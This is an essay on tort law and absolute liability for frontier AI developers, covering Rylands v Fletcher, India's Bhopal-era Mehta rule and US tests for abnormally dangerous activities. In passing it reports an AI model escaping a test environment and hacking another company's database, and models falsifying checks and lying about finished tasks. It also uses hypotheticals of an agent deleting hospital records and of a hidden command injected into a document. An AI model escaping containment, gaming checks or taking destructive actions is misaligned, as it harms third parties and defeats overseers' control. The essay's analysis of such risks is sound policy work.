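# Absolute enterprise liability for frontier AI developers

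## Fault, strict and absolute liability, and who makes and uses a frontier AI model

Absolute enterprise liability makes a company pay for all the harm its dangerous activity causes, however careful the company was, and removes the usual legal defences. It is a rule of tort law, which lets people who suffer harm seek compensation in court from whoever is responsible. The rule comes from the Supreme Court of India's *M.C. Mehta and Anr. vs. Union of India & Ors* (1986), a judgment about a gas leak from a factory in Delhi. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, would apply a similar rule to catastrophic harm from AI. The bill targets frontier developers, the companies that train or control the most capable general-purpose models.

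How much absolute liability would change depends on what a victim already has to prove. Suppose a software company sells a hospital an AI agent, a program that uses a model to carry out tasks on a computer by itself. The agent runs on a frontier developer's model. An administrator tells it to free up space on the servers, and it deletes files that the records system depends on. The hospital's computers stay down for two days. The hospital cancels operations and pays specialists to rebuild the system. One patient gets a drug she is allergic to because nobody can open her record. The hospital wants the model's developer to pay.

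### What the hospital has to prove

Under negligence, the ordinary rule, the hospital has to prove that the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have, and that this lack of care caused the loss. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* describes negligence as the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing US law. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that courts generally treat a breach of industry safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness, so the outcome depends heavily on what other developers do. The hospital has a good case if the developer skipped a test that its competitors run, and a much weaker one if every developer runs the same inadequate test.

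Courts also ask rather narrow questions about care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, law professor Weil gives the example of a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. The court asks whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the driver needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, the hospital can argue that the developer left out a known safeguard, but it will struggle to argue that nobody should have released an agent whose behaviour was so poorly understood. This gap is a large part of Weil's case for strict liability for frontier AI.

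The hospital may not need to see inside the model to show fault. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), the law professor Anat Lior observes that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can infer fault from that alone, an inference known as res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"). Ramakrishnan wants courts to develop a version for AI, under which a victim who shows that a model behaved in a clearly flawed way could go to the jury without further evidence of carelessness. This could plausibly apply to an agent that wipes out a hospital's records while tidying the servers.

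Negligence law also leaves a gap for purely financial loss, because it imposes a duty to avoid causing such loss only in narrow circumstances. The injured patient therefore has a stronger claim than the hospital has for its lost income. To close this gap, a statute would have to specify which losses are recoverable as well as remove the fault requirement.

Under product liability, the hospital's case would rest mostly on the product, not the developer's conduct. The hospital would have to prove a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than the law requires. One common test is whether it performed as safely as consumers legitimately expect. People often call this liability strict, but van der Merwe and colleagues describe it as a mixture that includes negligence-like standards and varies from state to state. It also applies only to products, and according to Ramakrishnan, no US state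 court has clearly settled whether software is one, although the first court to rule on an AI model was willing to treat it as a product. In the European Union, the revised Product Liability Directive of October 2024 covers software and AI, according to Bar and Bench's *When AI gets it wrong, who pays?*.

Under strict liability, a claimant doesn't have to prove carelessness or a defect. US law applies it to abnormally dangerous activities, which remain highly risky even when done carefully. Weil's examples are blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger. The hospital would have to show that developing or releasing the model is abnormally dangerous, and that the danger that makes it so caused the shutdown. The developer's testing record would no longer matter. The developer would still have some defences, which are easiest to see in the case that established the English rule of strict liability.

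### Rylands v Fletcher and its exceptions

In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), two mill owners hired an engineer and a contractor to build a reservoir. The site had old mine shafts beneath it, loosely filled with soil and rubbish. The builders noticed the shafts but took too little care over them, and when the reservoir filled, water broke through and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The House of Lords held the mill owners liable for the damage, even though they had not known about the shafts and nobody accused them of personal carelessness.

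The Lords adopted a rule that Mr Justice Blackburn had stated in the lower court. Under this rule, a person who, for his own purposes, brings onto his land something likely to do mischief if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". Lord Cairns tied this to "non-natural" uses of land, so the rule does not cover water that gathers and flows naturally. Lord Cranworth added that the owner is responsible "however careful he may have been".

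Blackburn himself mentioned two possible excuses, the victim's own default and an act of God. Later law filled out the list, and Osborne (1972), in a thesis on the rule in Canada, sets out five defences. Each has a counterpart in the hospital accident:

- Act of God, a natural event beyond human control. Lightning strikes the data centre and corrupts the agent's instructions halfway through the task.
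- Act of a stranger. A hacker hides a command in a document that the agent reads. The Privy Council (1913), in an Australian case about escaping water, excused an owner because a third person had caused the escape maliciously.
- The victim's own fault. The hospital gave the agent full control of its servers against the supplier's warnings.
- Consent. The hospital knew the risk and accepted it because it wanted the benefit of the agent.
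- Statutory authority. A statute authorised the very activity that caused the damage.

An AI developer would rely most on the exceptions for a stranger's act, the victim's fault and the victim's consent, because so much of the harm that AI can do depends on choices made by people other than the developer. The stranger exception alone could defeat many claims where a criminal misused a model.

The Rylands rule fits software badly. According to the textbook chapter *The Rule in Rylands V Fletcher*, it covers only physical objects that someone accumulates and that then escape and do damage. A model on a server is not much like the reservoir in the original case, so a court would have to reason by analogy or wait for a legislature.

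Absolute liability starts from the rule in *Rylands* but removes the exceptions. Once the activity falls under the rule, the hospital has to prove its harm and that the developer's activity caused it. The developer can no longer escape liability by pointing to the lightning, the hacker or the ignored warnings, unless they show that something else caused the harm. Taken literally, the rule lets a hospital that ignored every warning recover in full, and I see no easy way to avoid that result.

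### Why the enterprise should pay

The word "enterprise" refers to a separate idea, enterprise liability, the principle that a business should bear the accident costs typical of its activity as a cost of doing business. Keating (2001), in *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability*, traces it to the workers' compensation acts that England and the United States passed around 1900. Those acts made employers pay for injuries at work without proof of fault. In 1914 the legal scholar Jeremiah Smith argued that the acts contradicted the rest of accident law, which still required fault, and that the contradiction could not last.

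The best-known judicial argument for the principle came thirty years later, in the Supreme Court of California's *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). A bottle of Coca-Cola broke in a waitress's hand and cut nerves and muscles. She could not name any careless act by the bottler, but most of the judges let her win in negligence through res ipsa loquitur. Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but thought relying on negligence was pointless, and would have held the manufacturer liable for the defective bottle outright.

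Traynor argued partly from prevention. A manufacturer can foresee some hazards and stop others from recurring, while the public cannot, so the law should put the cost of injuries where it will do most to reduce those hazards. A company that pays for its accidents has a reason to consider them in its decisions, which economists call internalising costs. Traynor also wanted to spread losses, since an injury can ruin the victim, while a manufacturer can insure against it and pass the premium on in its prices. And he thought it unrealistic to expect a victim to disprove a company's evidence of care when only the company knows its manufacturing process, an argument that applies almost unchanged to AI.

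Keating puts more weight on fairness. Some accidents happen even when everybody takes reasonable care, and negligence law leaves their cost with the victims. He thinks those who profit from the activity should share it instead. The argument is strongest where the business can spread the cost among the people who benefit, a condition Keating himself states in *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability*.

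Logue (2026), in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, turns such conditions into a test for AI by asking what risk remains, who can reduce it and who can insure it. He thinks AI financial advice fails the test because market losses hit many customers at once and the adviser cannot control or insure them. The developer of a hospital agent seems to have more control, since it can at least change how the model behaves, but the losses may be harder to insure if thousands of hospitals run the same model and it fails in all of them in the same week.

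In *Escola*, Traynor used the phrase "absolute liability" for a milder rule than the Indian one. He still required a defect, and he limited the liability to normal and proper use and to injuries traceable to the product as it reached the market. *Escola* therefore does not support absolute liability in the Indian sense.

In company law, "enterprise liability" also means treating a corporate group as a single business when a tort victim seeks payment, as *Risky Business* (2017) proposes. The law normally treats each company as a separate person, so a parent can place a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with few assets and keep its own money out of reach. A statute can adopt the principle about accident costs, under which the AI business should pay the hospital, without changing this rule. The hospital might then be unable to collect from the parent if the subsidiary that released the model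 has too little money.

Absolute enterprise liability, as used here, has four features. The victim does not have to prove fault. The traditional exceptions to strict liability do not apply. The enterprise that runs and profits from the activity is liable, regardless of which employee or contractor made the mistake. Damages increase with the size of the enterprise, so that they are significant even for a large company.

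Unlike the proposal's other features, scaling damages to the developer's worth doesn't follow from the principle that a business should bear the costs of its accidents, because that principle gives no reason to charge the business more than those costs. The hospital loses the same amount whether the developer is worth one billion dollars or one trillion. The justification for scaling has to come from deterrence, and it needs its own defence.

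### From the base model to the user

The hospital's claim is against the developer, but several other parties were involved in the accident. The developer trained the base model on a huge body of text, then improved it with further training. Another firm may have modified the model by fine-tuning it (training it further on specialised data) or by building software around it. The software company was a deployer, meaning that it put the model to use in a product. The administrator was the user who gave the instruction. Lawyers and regulators call this sequence the value chain. Nobody in it can shift the blame to the model, which has no money and no legal personality, and Ramakrishnan notes that California now bars defendants from arguing in their defence that the AI acted autonomously.

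A developer's control over a model after release depends on the method of release. If customers can use the model only through the developer's servers, the developer can watch for suspicious use, repair faults and cut people off. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, a moderately skilled person can train the safeguards away, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Open release has benefits, such as letting outside researchers study the model closely, but under absolute liability the developer could have to pay for harm caused by versions it has never seen.

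Ramakrishnan thinks strict liability would make developers answer for too much of what others do with their models. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a crypto wallet, and a university that carelessly fine-tunes a sound model into a bad diagnostic tool. A fully general no-fault rule would hold the developer liable for both. He expects developers to respond by withholding useful capabilities, whose benefits go largely to other people.

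This is a good objection to a rule that covers all harm, but it is weaker against the version Weil defends, which covers only foreseeable harms that arise from what makes the activity abnormally dangerous. That version would probably not cover harm from ordinary programming lessons. An absolute rule has no such boundary unless its drafters write one in, and much of the dispute between the two scholars is about whether anyone can draw that boundary in advance for a technology with so many uses.

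When several parties are liable, the law also has to decide how much each must pay. Suppose the hospital loses $10 million and a court assigns 20 per cent of the responsibility to the developer, 30 per cent to the firm that modified the model and 50 per cent to the software company, which has gone bankrupt. If each party owes only its own share, the hospital cannot recover the software company's $5 million. Under joint and several liability, it can collect the whole $10 million from the developer, who must then recover what it can from the others and so bears the risk that firms downstream cannot pay. Lior told Axios that frontier developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, though she would let hosts and deployers share it when their own choices warrant it.

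A model can cause harm with no downstream company or user involved, because developers use their strongest models internally, mainly to speed up AI research. In July 2026 an OpenAI model got out of a contained test environment and hacked into another company's online database, which Ramakrishnan cites as the first known case of its kind. Product liability would be hard to apply because OpenAI had not sold or distributed the model. Negligence still applies, and so would a strict or absolute liability rule if its wording covered development as well as release.

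## How India created absolute liability after Bhopal, and how it has worked

On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic gas, leaked from a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, and the wind carried it into the crowded settlements beside the plant. Union Carbide India Limited, which was 50.9 per cent owned by the American chemical company Union Carbide Corporation, ran the factory. The Supreme Court of India created absolute liability two years later, in a case about a separate gas leak, in Delhi. The Bhopal claims ended in a settlement, so no trial tested the new rule against Union Carbide.

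Estimates of the death toll have risen over time. In 1986 they ran as high as 2,100, and the Indian government used a figure of 2,660 when it sued later that year. Official records now list 5,295 deaths and 568,292 injuries, according to Chemistry World's *Indian supreme court ruling effectively ends Bhopal compensation claims from Dow*. *New Public Liability Insurance Rules in India*, by the insurance specialist Vaid (2025), gives 15,000 to 20,000 deaths. Early counts were a poor basis for compensation, partly because the gas could make people ill long after the leak.

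### The Bhopal claims in New York

American lawyers filed the first lawsuit in the United States four days after the leak. Eventually there were 145 lawsuits, on behalf of about 200,000 people. India's government passed a law giving itself the sole right to represent the victims and filed its own complaint in New York. *Bhopal in the Federal Courts* (Krishnan, 2020) traces how all these claims failed.

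Judge John Keenan of the United States District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed the Bhopal claims in *In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster* (1986). He relied on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case when another country's courts are a more suitable place to hear it. The claimants had argued that Indian courts could not handle the litigation. Their expert, the law professor Marc Galanter, described long delays and testified that a search of the main Indian law reports for 1914 to 1965 had found only 613 tort cases. Keenan accepted that India had roughly a tenth as many judges per person as the United States.

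Keenan still preferred the evidence of two senior Indian advocates, who said that Indian courts could speed up urgent cases. One of them cited the Supreme Court's handling of a case about a gas leak in Delhi, the case that would produce absolute liability. He also thought Indian judges had enough law to work with, since much American law on complex technology went back to *Rylands v Fletcher*, which the Supreme Court of India refused to follow six months later.

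Keenan's conditions were that Union Carbide accept the jurisdiction of the Indian courts and agree to satisfy any judgment they gave. In the Supreme Court of India's *Union Carbide Corporation Etc. Etc v. Union Of India Etc. Etc* (1991), Chief Justice Ranganath Misra recounted that the American appeals court upheld the first condition but thought the second rested on a legal mistake. Union Carbide could still resist an Indian judgment in the United States by arguing that the Indian courts had denied it due process, meaning fair legal procedure.

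### The oleum leak and the new rule

The Delhi case began when M.C. Mehta asked the Supreme Court to shut several chemical and fertiliser units of a company, Shriram, because they endangered the people around them. On 4 and 6 December 1985, while his petition was pending, oleum gas escaped from one of the units. The Delhi Legal Aid and Advice Board and the Delhi Bar Association then asked the court to award compensation to the people harmed. Three judges let Shriram restart its plants on conditions and sent the questions about compensation to a bench of five. That bench finished hearing arguments on 15 December 1986 and gave its judgment within days.

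The Supreme Court of India applied the new rule to any enterprise in a "hazardous or inherently dangerous industry" that threatens the health and safety of its workers and people living nearby. Such an enterprise owes the community an absolute duty to make sure its dangerous activity harms nobody. The duty is non-delegable, so the enterprise cannot escape it by handing the work to someone else. Chief Justice P.N. Bhagwati, who wrote the judgment, did not define "hazardous", and his only example of a covered accident was an escape of toxic gas.

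He argued that when the state permits a company to run a dangerous activity for profit, the law must presume that the permission is conditional on the company absorbing the cost of accidents as part of its overheads. He also relied on the company's better knowledge of the hazards and its power to prevent them, much as Justice Traynor had in the Coca-Cola case.

Bhagwati gave much less attention to the exceptions in *Rylands*. He listed them but did not discuss them individually. Instead, he set the whole rule aside because it came from a nineteenth-century economy and could not guide a country where dangerous industries had become necessary to development. India, he wrote, no longer needed "the crutches of a foreign legal order". His argument about overheads gives some reason to make a company pay after a storm or an act of sabotage, because the damage from either is a cost of keeping dangerous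 material. It gives much less reason to fully compensate a person who caused his own injury, and Bhagwati did not discuss such a case.

He then wrote that the amount of compensation must be "co-related to the magnitude and capacity of the enterprise" so that it acts as a deterrent. The judgment sets no formula or ceiling for the amount. It also leaves open whether "capacity" means assets, profits or turnover, which would matter a great deal for an AI developer with a high valuation and large losses.

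The oleum victims received nothing from the judgment itself. Their claims relied on a part of the constitution that protects fundamental rights, and it was unclear whether a private company like Shriram counted as part of the state under it. The judges said they had not had enough time to decide this, so they declined to set up a special process to investigate the claims. They told the Legal Aid Board to file ordinary lawsuits for the victims within two months, at the Delhi Administration's expense, and asked the High Court to assign judges to hear them quickly.

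### The settlement of 1989

Meanwhile the Indian government had sued Union Carbide in Bhopal for about $3.3 billion. In December 1987 the district judge ordered the company to deposit Rs 3.5 billion as interim compensation, which the High Court reduced to Rs 2.5 billion. Both sides appealed to the Supreme Court, and the appeals led to settlement talks. In February 1989 the court approved a payment of $470 million, about a seventh of what the government had sought, to settle all claims arising from the disaster.

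The Supreme Court of India's *Union Carbide Corporation vs. Union of India Etc* (1989) justified the settlement by the duty to get the victims immediate relief. When victims' groups challenged it, Misra estimated that a trial and two appeals would have taken around 20 years. He also thought absolute liability could have made the victims' position worse. Union Carbide's assets in India were worth about Rs 1 billion, less than a seventh of the settlement, so the victims would have had to collect anything beyond that in the United States. Misra warned that Union Carbide could challenge a judgment there if it rested on a basis of liability that American law did not accept.

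No court had to decide whether that attack would have worked. The American appeals court had noted that New York generally enforces foreign money judgments unless the foreign system lacks impartial tribunals or fair procedures, or the foreign court had no jurisdiction over the defendant. An unfamiliar rule of liability is not obviously an unfair procedure. But the victims, unlike Union Carbide, could not wait years for a court to settle the question.

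The court based the amount on rough estimates of how many people had died or been hurt. The government later counted far more victims in most of the large categories. The Supreme Court of India's *Union of India & Ors. versus M/s. Union Carbide Corporation & Ors* (2023) sets the two counts side by side:

| Category | Assumed in 1989 | Counted later |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 3,000 | 5,295 |
| Temporary disability | 20,000 | 35,455 |
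| Minor injury | 50,000 | 527,894 |

The settlement comes to about $820 for each of the roughly 573,000 recognised victims. They received more rupees than that sum was originally worth, because the fund earned interest and the dollar rose against the rupee. The authorities paid about Rs 15.5 billion in a first round. In 2004, nearly 20 years after the leak, the Supreme Court ordered them to divide the surplus among people whose claims they had already settled, which roughly doubled each award. The two rounds average about Rs 53,000 per victim. Injured people got between Rs 50,000 and Rs 400,000, and people who had merely been in the affected areas that night got Rs 50,000.

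In 2010 the government asked the court to add to the settlement, citing the higher numbers of victims, its own spending on relief and environmental damage. By 2022 it was asking for Rs 122 billion to Rs 140 billion, depending on the method of adjustment, or very roughly $1.5 billion to $1.7 billion. The court refused in March 2023. The judges held that only fraud could invalidate a settlement, and the government had not alleged fraud. The government had also opposed the victims' earlier attempts to reopen the case.

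The judges also did not accept that the fund had been too small. Minor injuries accounted for most of the extra claim, and Union Carbide's lawyers argued that the number of these cases had grown because the government chose to extend payments to more people once it had money to spare. Rs 500 million was still undistributed. The judges criticised the government for never buying the medical insurance that the court had told it to buy in 1991, which was meant to cover at least 100,000 people who might fall ill later, including children not yet born. The Leaflet reported that survivors' organisations called the decision a "judicial assault on the rights of victim survivors".

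The government's death toll was over 75 per cent higher than the court had assumed. When a settlement ends all future claims, the victims or the state bear the loss from that kind of error. A large AI accident could create the same pressure to settle early, and its effects could be at least as hard to count.

### Whether the rule was binding

In 1991 it was unclear whether absolute liability was Indian law. Misra had sat on the Mehta bench, but he now called its statement of the rule "essentially obiter", meaning that the judges had not needed it to decide the case and later courts need not follow it. He reasoned that the bench had awarded no compensation, because it could not conclude that Shriram counted as part of the state. The principal judgment in the 1991 case left the point open.

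The Supreme Court of India settled it in *Indian Council for Enviro-Legal Action* (1996), a case about the village of Bichhri. Chemical companies there had made an industrial acid without the necessary permits in 1988 and 1989, producing around 2,440 tonnes of toxic sludge. They stored some of the sludge, spread much of the rest over the land and hid it under soil. The waste contaminated about 350 hectares and made well water unfit for people or cattle.

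The companies' lawyer argued that England and other Commonwealth countries did not accept absolute liability and that *Rylands* was the correct rule. The judges reviewed how courts abroad had changed the *Rylands* rule. In 1994 the House of Lords had excused a tannery whose solvent polluted a water company's well, because the tannery could not have foreseen that kind of damage. The High Court of Australia had made the rule part of ordinary negligence. The Indian judges chose the Mehta rule as simpler and more practical for Indian conditions.

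The court also rejected Misra's view that the rule was obiter. It reasoned that the earlier bench had needed to state the rule because it had told the oleum victims to sue on the basis of it. This is a reasonable answer. The court confirmed that the rule was binding and held the Bichhri companies absolutely liable for the harm to the villagers, the soil and the groundwater.

But the companies would very likely have lost under negligence too, because they had operated illegally, ignored closure orders and disobeyed the court. The judges also relied, for the cleanup of the land, on the Environment (Protection) Act of 1986, which let the central government order the work and recover the cost from the companies. One expert body had put that cost at more than Rs 400 million in 1994.

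### Fixed payments and an unused fund

By then Parliament had created a faster route for small claims. The Public Liability Insurance Act of 1991 was a response to the Mehta judgment, according to the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *The Management of Environment Relief Fund*. The Act requires anyone who owns a business handling hazardous substances to pay victims fixed sums after an accident, regardless of fault, and to carry insurance for those payments. Victims apply to the Collector, a district official, without having to sue. A court can still award a victim more, in which case the owner pays the difference.

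As Vaid explains, the Act also created a second layer of cover. Each owner pays an amount equal to its insurance premium into an Environment Relief Fund. If claims from an accident exceed the owner's policy limit, the fund pays up to the same limit again, and the owner pays the rest.

Payments were very small for decades. The payment for a death was Rs 25,000 until 2024, according to the insurance business PBPartners. The Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change's *Public Liability Insurance (Amendment) Rules, 2024* (2024) raised this to Rs 500,000, or about $6,000, plus up to Rs 150,000 for medical expenses. A person with total permanent disability also receives Rs 500,000. Someone in hospital for more than three days can claim lost wages of up to Rs 25,000 a month for three months. The maximum for damaged private property is Rs 5 million, ten times the payment for a death.

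The 2024 rules also raised the maximum insurance cover from Rs 50 million per accident to Rs 2.5 billion. This would still not cover another Bhopal, because the payments for 5,295 deaths would come to about Rs 2.65 billion, before any payments to the injured. Vaid mainly objects that each company's insurance limit depends on its paid-up capital, the money its shareholders have put in, rather than on how dangerous its work is. A company with little capital and a very hazardous plant can therefore have too little cover.

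A worse problem is that hardly anyone uses the relief fund. In 2020 the National Green Tribunal, a specialised environmental court, called it a "travesty of justice" that the money remained unspent 29 years after the Act, The Hindu reported. The fund then held Rs 8.81 billion, and by March 2023 it had grown to Rs 10.62 billion, around $130 million. The Rajya Sabha's *Compensation from ERF* (2024) records a member of the upper house of Parliament asking in July 2024 why the fund had paid no compensation for five years. A minister confirmed that it had released nothing in that time, Kumar reported in Business Standard. Before the 2024 rules, victims could easily have been unaware of their right to claim. A company that has an accident must now tell the people affected about that right.

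### The Visakhapatnam leak

The National Green Tribunal has its own power to make companies pay without proof of fault. Parliament created it in 2010 and instructed it to apply this no-fault principle to accidents. The tribunal used this power after a gas leak killed at least 11 people on 7 May 2020 at a plant in Visakhapatnam owned by LG Polymers, an Indian subsidiary of a South Korean group.

The next day, before anyone had filed a claim, the tribunal ordered LG Polymers to deposit Rs 500 million (then around $6.6 million). According to Scroll.in's *Vizag gas leak case*, it based the amount on the company's financial worth and the extent of the damage, which in practice is close to the Mehta formula. The amount was provisional, and the tribunal did not explain how it weighed the two factors clearly enough for another company to predict what it would owe.

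LG Polymers objected that the tribunal had no power to start a case on its own initiative. SCC Online reports that the tribunal rejected this, citing its purpose of providing relief to victims and restoring the environment. According to The Wire, the tribunal held the company absolutely liable on 3 June and directed that the deposit go to the victims and to environmental restoration. Twelve days later the Supreme Court froze the payments for ten days while the state's High Court dealt with related petitions, according to The Tribune's *Supreme Court stays disbursal of relief in Vizag gas leak case*.

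This was much faster than Bhopal. The company had to deposit money within days of the accident, so victims did not depend on its willingness to settle or on a judgment in another country. The speed came more from the tribunal's power to order a deposit at the start than from the absence of defences. A legislature could give the same power to a court that applied ordinary strict liability.

The Indian record is therefore weak evidence about absolute liability itself. The Bhopal victims were paid under a settlement, the oleum victims were told to sue, and the Bichhri companies had plainly broken the law. None of these cases shows a careful company losing at trial only because the *Rylands* exceptions no longer applied. The record is better evidence about how victims collect compensation. They got money when someone had already secured it, and even then they could wait decades for part of it.

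### Whether Indian courts could apply the rule to AI

Judges made the rule, so in principle they could extend it to AI. The 1996 judgment has the broader wording. Bhagwati's version mentions a factory and its neighbours, while the 1996 version applies to anyone who carries on a hazardous or inherently dangerous activity and thereby causes loss to another person. If a court accepted that developing a frontier model is hazardous, this wording could make the developer liable to the hospital whose records an AI agent deleted. Bhagwati's reasons would also apply, since the developer knows far more than the hospital about how the model can fail.

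However, the oleum, Bichhri and Visakhapatnam cases all involved chemicals that escaped from industrial sites, and nobody had to argue for long about whether those chemicals were hazardous. An AI case would start with that argument, and a cautious judge could limit the rule to physical dangers without contradicting any of the earlier decisions.

Parliament has also kept its own scheme, the 1991 Act, limited to businesses that handle hazardous substances. Vaid calls the 2024 amendments a missed opportunity because they left this limit in place. She points to a bridge collapse at Morbi and a stampede at Tirumala, which caused deaths but fell outside the Act. She proposes extending compulsory insurance to every business that deals with the public. She doesn't discuss AI, but such a law could cover many AI companies without anyone having to decide whether AI is hazardous. If it kept the present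 list of payments, which covers death, injury and property damage, it would do little for the hospital's lost income.

There is a good case for leaving the extension to Parliament. Bhagwati justified the rule by presuming that a company accepts the cost of accidents when it receives permission to operate. A developer can only plan for that cost, or insure against it, if it knows the rule before it releases the model, and judges usually announce a new rule after the harm has happened. Supporters of a judicial extension can reply that Shriram had no warning either, and that waiting for a statute leaves the victims of the first serious accident to prove negligence.

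A court also cannot create the arrangements that get victims paid. Parliament had to legislate to require insurance, set up a relief fund and give the Green Tribunal its powers, and it has also dealt with nuclear accidents by statute. For AI, the difficulty of collecting damages abroad may matter most, since many leading developers are American. An Indian court that held one of them absolutely liable could face Misra's problem again if the company had few assets in India. A statute could require developers to hold insurance or post security in India before they offer their models there.

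## Whether developing frontier AI counts as an abnormally dangerous activity

To hold a frontier developer liable without proof of fault, a court would first have to find the developer's activity abnormally dangerous. In the United States, a judge decides this rather than a jury, as Weil explained to Filan in the interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*. The judge would also have to decide which steps in the value chain are abnormally dangerous. If training a model qualifies but fine-tuning it does not, the developer faces strict liability, while the firm that fine-tuned the model is liable only for negligence.

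### The American and Indian tests

Most American courts follow the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Section 520, published in 1977, lists six factors:

- a high degree of risk of some harm to people, land or belongings
- the likelihood that the harm will be great
- the inability to eliminate the risk by taking reasonable care
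- the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage
- the unsuitability of the activity to the place where it happens
- the extent to which its dangers outweigh its value to the community

A claimant needs more than one of the six factors, but not all of them. Courts usually start with whether reasonable care can avoid the hazard. In a 1990 case about a chemical leak from a railway tank car, Judge Richard Posner reasoned that if people can avoid a hazard by being careful, negligence works well enough without a stricter rule.

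Section 20 of the Restatement (Third), published in 2010, has only two conditions. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be one of common usage. Common usage is one of several factors in the older test, but as Ramakrishnan points out, it rules out strict liability in the newer one.

The Indian category of hazardous or inherently dangerous industry has no such list of factors. A developer could not avoid it by showing that AI is in common use or that care would have removed the risk. The category is therefore easier to satisfy, but it is also hard to limit because many ordinary industries are dangerous to someone. Parliament limited its 1991 Act by tying it to hazardous substances, but no equivalent list exists for model capabilities.

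A frontier model can cause harm while a company trains it, while staff use it internally, and after release. The six American factors come out roughly as follows at each stage:

| Factor | Training | Internal use | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Weak, unless someone steals the model | Disputed | Disputed |
| Great harm | Met for the strongest models | Met for the strongest models | Met for the strongest models |
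| Care cannot remove the risk | Disputed | Disputed | Disputed, but likeliest for open weights |
| Not common usage | Met | Met for unreleased models | Disputed |
| Unsuited to the place | Little bearing | Depends on network access | Little bearing |
| Dangers outweigh value | Probably not met | Probably not met | Probably not met |

The factor about place is easier to apply to a quarry than to a data centre. The nearest equivalent for a model is the network it runs on, since an untested agent can do more damage on a machine connected to the internet than in a sealed test environment. The factor about value is a more serious obstacle to classing frontier AI development as abnormally dangerous. A judge would hesitate to find that a technology's dangers outweigh its usefulness when millions of people rely on it and many of its benefits go to people who never pay the developer.

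### Whether reasonable care removes the risk

The strongest models could almost certainly do serious damage. Ramakrishnan quotes an April 2026 announcement by Anthropic that one of its newest models had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities across all the major operating systems and web browsers. An attacker could use such a model to look for ways into the systems that hospitals and power companies depend on.

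This is good evidence that the harm could be great, but much weaker evidence that the risk remains when developers take reasonable care, because a careful developer restricts what it releases. Anthropic first gave one powerful model only to selected parties, including organisations that look after critical infrastructure. When it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added safeguards that pass queries on some topics to a less capable model. Such precautions offer much less protection once someone steals a model or its developer publishes the weights.

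There is also some evidence that care falls short. Ramakrishnan cites a May 2026 report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, in which developers said their models had circumvented constraints, falsified checks and lied to users about finishing tasks. Some developers spend a lot of money trying to prevent this behaviour, so ordinary care evidently doesn't eliminate it yet. It is harder to say whether the remaining misbehaviour poses a highly significant risk of physical harm, since a model that lies about a coding task usually injures nobody.

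Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, raised the possibility of treating the training and deployment of advanced AI as abnormally dangerous. He argues that nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe, so a developer can follow best practice and still release a dangerous one. When a critic wrote that even Weil thought the legal definition very unlikely to fit, Weil objected, though fairly cautiously. He thinks the evidence shows that reasonable care may not bring the risk of catastrophe below the legal threshold, but he expects this to be controversial and says courts are unlikely to adopt the classification by applying existing doctrine mechanically. He calls this step a "substantial doctrinal innovation" that is still consistent with the reason the category exists.

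Renee Henson, whom Ramakrishnan cites alongside Weil as a defender of strict liability for AI, applies the six factors to a much narrower system, the software American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues found in 2019 that one such tool passed over Black patients who were sicker than the white patients it selected, because it used predicted cost as a measure of need. The manufacturer found the same pattern in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the bias by 84 per cent. Henson treats the remaining 16 per cent as a risk that care cannot remove, and concludes that the tool arguably meets the factors on risk, severity and care.

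Henson's example supports negligence at least as well as strict liability. The manufacturer could remove most of the bias by changing what the software predicted, and she accepts that a court might find the original harm foreseeable. Her other example is a better argument for strict liability, because the precaution that the developers should have taken is difficult to name. Researchers have found that AI systems can tell a patient's race from an X-ray, but the researchers could not explain how. Henson imagines a cancer detector that detects race in this way and misdiagnoses Black patients more often, although its makers never gave it any information about race.

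Henson would add a new factor to the test, the inability to foresee the harm even with reasonable care, and would let that factor alone decide a case. This seems to conflict with the Restatement (Third), which requires a *foreseeable* risk. The two are compatible if a developer can foresee that a model may fail badly but not how. But the makers of almost any new technology could say the same, so courts would have to rely mainly on the severity of the possible harm to keep the category of abnormally dangerous activities narrow.

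### Common usage

The Restatement (Third) excludes activities in common usage from strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. Although more than a billion people use AI, the relevant activity is developing frontier models, which only a few companies do. The Restatement (Second) describes an activity as in common usage if the great mass of people, or many people in the community, customarily do it. Weil considers it clear that frontier AI development doesn't meet this description for now, given the enormous computing resources that training requires.

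Releasing a frontier model may count as common usage even though few companies develop such models. The commentary to the Restatement (Third) treats the supply of electricity and gas as common usage even if a single company runs the network, because its wires and pipes reach most buildings. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users looks rather similar, but a training run or a model that only the developer's staff can use does not. The common-usage condition therefore favours strict liability most for training and internal use, which the public sees least.

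Henson would drop common usage from the test when it is applied to AI. She argues that the public has not accepted risks it doesn't know about, and cites a survey in which only 30 per cent of Americans recognised all six examples of everyday AI. Her comparison with aircraft is more persuasive. The Restatement (Second) makes aircraft operators strictly liable for damage on the ground, although flying is common, because people below cannot avoid a falling plane. Someone who loses power in an AI-assisted attack on the grid is just as helpless, whether or not she has ever used a chatbot. But the drafters dealt with aircraft in a separate section, which suggests that AI may need its own rule too.

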